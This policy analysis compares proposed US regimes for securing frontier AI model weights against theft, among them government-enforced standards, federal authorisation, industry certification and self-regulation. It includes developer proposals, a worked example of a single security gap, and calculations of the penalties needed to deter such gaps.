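In a 2025 study, Mitch and colleagues looked for a suitable template in US rules for chemical plants, the electricity grid, nuclear reactors, health records, payment cards, defence contractors' data and classified information held by contractors. One of the study's tables adds an eighth regime, FedRAMP, which authorises cloud services for federal agencies. They also interviewed 17 people from government, the AI industry and cybersecurity, though relatively few worked for AI developers at the time.

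The researchers found that a regime needs four elements: leadership with enough legal power, staff and expertise; clear security requirements; a way to verify that organisations meet them; and some means of enforcement. Security gaps were more common where one element was weak. FedRAMP, for example, had sound requirements but too little capacity to process applications, and some agencies used unauthorised cloud services while they waited. They also found that regimes seldom impose their penalties. Most give an organisation time to correct a failing and punish only serious, repeated or wilful violations.

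From these elements they built three possible regimes for AI, and added a fourth option that relies on voluntary cooperation. Their ratings are as follows:

| Option | Who sets and checks the requirements | Security achieved | Likely compliance | Burden on industry |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Government-enforced standards | A federal institute with powers from a new law | High | High | Heavy |
| Authorisation for federal use | Procurement officials and an accredited outside assessor | Medium | Medium | Medium |
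| Industry certification | A consortium and an outside auditor | Medium-low | Medium-low | Light |
| Self-regulation with government help | Each developer | Low | Low | Light |

Under the first option, Congress would give an institute in the Commerce Department power over developers, and a five-member board would make the major decisions. The institute would sort models by training compute. Developers of models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations would have to plan for attacks by national governments, admit inspectors and undergo mock attacks by government hackers. Developers of models between 10²³ and 10²⁶ would face annual audits against a fixed list of controls, and those with models below that range would certify themselves.

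The second option needs no new statute, because the White House could write security conditions into the rules for federal purchases. These conditions would apply only to developers that want to sell to the government. Under the third option, developers would join a consortium voluntarily but would then have to follow its standards and decisions. The fourth would offer developers technical standards, intelligence about attackers, staff vetting and mock attacks, all of which they could refuse.

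These ratings are judgements about how each design ought to work, since the researchers had too little data on actual security performance to say which approach is best. The ratings are also rough. For example, the study describes the burden of industry certification as light in one table and moderate in another. Government-enforced standards get a higher security rating than federal authorisation because developers could not opt out of them. Yet they would generally aim for SL3 and SL4, while the top tier of federal authorisation, for models that handle secret data, would require the equivalent of SL5.

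The compute thresholds would also need revising. GPT-4, which OpenAI released in 2023, took about 2 × 10²⁵ operations to train, so the middle tier would cover models trained with a two-hundredth of that. Auditing every such developer annually could occupy all the available auditors with models that no foreign state would bother to steal. Ball objects to model thresholds in general, because frontier models soon become ordinary and developers now change their models almost weekly. He would regulate the company as a whole, including its internal models and research practices. This makes sense for weight security, since a thief who gets into a developer's network can look for the most valuable model.

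### What developers and researchers have proposed

Under the lightest of the main proposals, the government would write good standards and let developers choose whether to follow them. Banerjee and Aarne want NIST to publish voluntary security frameworks, with concrete technical guidance for each stage of a model's life. They also recommend mock attacks led by the intelligence agencies, a centre for sharing threat information, and new research programmes, but not compulsory audits.

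NIST could fill a gap in existing standards. Mitch and colleagues compared 126 measures from RAND's middle security levels with existing standards and found that several had no detailed standard, including ways to monitor how software interacts with the weights. They consider standard-setting cheap and low-risk, and expect it to make any later regulation easier. RAND's controls for SL3 have since supplied some of the missing detail. But Banerjee and Aarne say that market incentives alone are unlikely to produce the necessary investment, and a voluntary framework would not change those incentives.

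Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, proposed a more organised form of self-regulation on 14 July 2026. In *A Framework for Frontier AI and the Dawning of a New Age*, he argues that AI with the full range of human cognitive abilities is probably only a few years away. He wants a standards body modelled on FINRA. *The U.S. Is About to Design an AI Regulator*, by Nguyen, Tabassi and Duffy, describes FINRA as an industry-funded organisation that oversees stockbrokers under a federal regulator's supervision. AI companies would pay for the new body, and most of its board would be independent experts. Developers would at first submit models for testing voluntarily, up to 30 days before release. Once the tests had proved reliable, a model would have to pass them before its developer could offer it in the United States.

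One advantage of the plan is that companies it would cover support it. The heads of Microsoft, OpenAI and xAI endorsed it within about a day, according to TechCentral. Salaries under the plan could also be higher than a government agency can pay. But the plan mainly concerns what models can do when the public uses them. It would only encourage developers to strengthen their cybersecurity, according to The Indian Express' *Demis Hassabis says AGI could arrive within years*. A test 30 days before release also comes too late to protect weights that have been on the developer's servers for months.

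The standards body that the AI companies are now building may lack FINRA's most important feature, government oversight. OpenAI said on 15 September that it was working with Anthropic and Google on the body, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are working to create an AI standards body* (2026). The Information's *Google, OpenAI and Anthropic AI Safety Group Takes Shape* reports that they plan to launch it without such oversight, by the end of the year or early in 2027. If so, the AI body, unlike the nuclear operators' institute, would have no regulator to back it when it tried to discipline the companies that fund it.

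The White House accord has a similar timetable. On 3 December its signatories agreed to hire an external auditor by the end of the month and to have minimum internal controls by 31 January 2027, according to CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday*. The announcement does not mention theft of model weights.

OpenAI's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2 June 2026) proposes a federal statute that would adopt the common parts of the California, New York and Illinois laws and override state rules on the same risks. Developers would have to protect unreleased weights against hackers and insiders, and hire an independent auditor every year. Outside assessors certified by the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), a Commerce Department body, would periodically examine subjects including the security of frontier models. CAISI would also test the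 most capable models beforehand but could not block their release, and a developer could go ahead if the tests overran a deadline.

This would improve on the state laws, because a certified assessor would examine security itself as well as whether the developer had followed its own plan. OpenAI argues that decisions about frontier risks belong to democratic governments, and that a single national law would give companies certainty. The blueprint does not specify a security level or the size of fines. It would require companies to report unauthorised access to sensitive weights even if no one had been injured, which California does not require. However, it introduces that duty as covering incidents "involving deployed models", so a company might argue that it need not report the theft of a model it had never released.

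Ball would have the government license several private bodies to certify developers. Developers that opted in would in return be protected from lawsuits over harm their customers caused by misusing their models. He argues that a central regulator would adapt too slowly, and that competing private bodies could try different methods and drop those that fail. In its blueprint, OpenAI rejects such blanket protection because it thinks developers should remain answerable for severe harm.

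The reward is poorly suited to encouraging weight security. The protection concerns customers, not thieves, so it would be worth no more to a developer with valuable, badly guarded weights than to one with nothing worth stealing. A certifier could still require good security, and a developer that feared lawsuits might then pay for it. Competition between certifiers is a bigger worry, given how leniently Gujarat's auditors and the payment card scanners treated the companies that chose them. Ball includes safeguards against certifiers competing to be lenient, and the government could withdraw a lenient certifier's licence. But officials would first have to recheck some of the certifier's work, which requires much of the expertise that private certification was supposed to supply.

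The most demanding proposals would set security duties in statute and send inspectors to check compliance. Mitch and colleagues' first option does this, and Belfield reaches a similar point in stages, starting with disclosure. His main addition is that a government could make access to the newest AI chips conditional on compliance, which a developer would fear more than a fine. Governments could do this because many steps in the chip supply chain have only one to three manufacturers worldwide, whereas sensitive nuclear goods have between six and 59. The approach would stop working if better algorithms or training spread across many small sites made large concentrations of chips unnecessary.

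Anthropic's Dario Amodei also wants a federal agency, modelled on the one that regulates aviation. According to Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026), the agency would be able to block model releases from its first day. That is a stronger power than Hassabis or OpenAI would give anyone at the start. But blocking a release doesn't protect a model's weights from theft, so the agency would need separate powers over security.

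### One security gap under four regimes

An imaginary developer shows how RAND's options would differ in practice. It has annual revenue of $20 billion and a model trained with more than 10²⁶ operations. It meets SL3 except at one rented data centre, where a dozen administrators can copy the weights directly, bypassing the software meant to make copying hard. As in the earlier incentive example, closing this gap would cost $20 million but save the developer only $10 million on average.

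**Government-enforced standards.** Under RAND's proposal, the developer must submit a security plan, and the institute's inspectors compare it with what they find at the data centre. The proposal does not fix how often they visit the most powerful developers. If they visit once a year and always spot the problem, they will take six months on average to find a gap that opens at a random time. The developer then has 30 days to correct a critical failing, or 90 days for a moderate one. For a critical failing corrected 30 days late, the suggested fines are $10 million at the outset plus $5 million for each day late, or $160 million in total.

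These fines begin only when a developer fails to carry out its correction plan, so a developer that knows about the gap can wait for the inspectors to find it, spend the $20 million then, and pay nothing extra. The proposal limits this by requiring quarterly risk reports and protecting whistleblowers. A law could go further and fine any developer that knowingly left a serious gap out of its reports.

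**Authorisation for federal use.** An accredited assessor chosen by the developer examines the developer's security before any agency may use the model. The lowest tier requires the equivalent of SL1 to SL3, so a developer just short of SL3 might pass without closing the gap. That developer would clearly fail the middle tier, which requires SL4. An authorisation might last two years, with automatic scans and occasional audits in between. A scan for software flaws would probably miss the administrators' access, because it is deliberate.

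The cost of leaving the gap open depends on how much the developer values federal business. If that business earns $50 million a year in profit, a 20% chance of losing it for one year is an expected loss of $10 million, just enough to justify the repair. A developer with no federal customers loses nothing. A developer with many federal customers may still keep its best unreleased model outside the scheme. Mitch and colleagues noted in 2025 that developers could supply agencies through approved cloud services without applying the full federal controls to their own development systems.

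**Industry certification.** If the developer has joined the consortium, an outside auditor should find the gap at the first or a later audit, and a committee that includes the developer's competitors decides what to do. The committee can demand a correction, then suspend the certificate and publish the failing. Suspension could be expensive if large customers insist on certified suppliers. But the members also write the standard, and if several of them have similar administrators, the standard may allow the practice. Publishing an uncorrected gap would also help thieves, so the committee might reasonably keep the most serious failings secret. If the developer has not joined, nobody outside it checks for the gap.

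**Self-regulation with government help.** The developer finds the gap itself or invites a government team to attack its systems. Such a team could be very good. One from CISA spent eight months testing a federal agency, while commercial tests typically last two or three months. But the government has few such teams, and CISA lost some of its testing staff in 2025. The developer may also hesitate to show officials its weaknesses.

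A successful mock theft could still change the developer's decision if it showed that the gap was much more dangerous than the developer had assumed. If the test confirmed the original estimate, the developer would have a precise description of the gap but still no financial reason to close it.

Only government-enforced standards would apply to this developer whether or not it wanted certificates, contracts or advice. They would also take the longest to set up, because Congress would have to pass a law and the institute would have to hire people who can recognise such a gap. Industry certification could begin sooner and train some of those people. A later law could adopt the consortium's technical standard and use its auditors, provided the regulator set the minimum level and assigned the auditors itself.

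### How large a penalty has to be

The expected penalty must reach $10 million to change this developer's decision. The table gives the highest fine the developer could face and how high its chance of being caught and fined that full amount would need to be.

| Rule | Highest fine for this developer | Chance needed |
|---|---:|---:|
| California SB 53 | $1 million per violation | Too small even at 100% |
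| New York and Illinois | $3 million for a repeat violation | Too small even at 100% |
| EU AI Act | $600 million (3% of turnover) | 1.7% |
| RAND's proposal, "significant" violation | $10 million | 100% |
| RAND's proposal, overall cap | $400 million (2% of revenue) | 2.5% |

California's fine is ten times too small even if the state is certain to discover the gap. If the chance of discovery were one in two, a court would have to find 20 separate violations for the total to be large enough. It might find none, because the law penalises a developer for departing from its published plan, and the plan may not cover administrators at rented data centres. The New York and Illinois laws have the same weakness, although an auditor in Illinois might at least notice a departure from the plan.

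The maximum European fine is large enough to deter such a gap even if the Commission would catch only one in 60. But the Commission would have to establish that security just below SL3 is not "adequate", and regulators rarely impose the maximum. A fine of $60 million, a tenth of the maximum, would need a 17% chance of detection to deter the gap. Annual inspections of a handful of developers could easily achieve that, but occasional requests for documents might not.

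Stopping work could be more effective than any of the American fines. RAND's first option would let the institute halt training until a developer had corrected a serious or repeated failing. Assuming a halt would cost this developer $10 million a day, a one-in-seven chance of a week's halt would justify the repair. A halt would also stop the developer from adding a more capable model to a data centre where a dozen people could still copy it.
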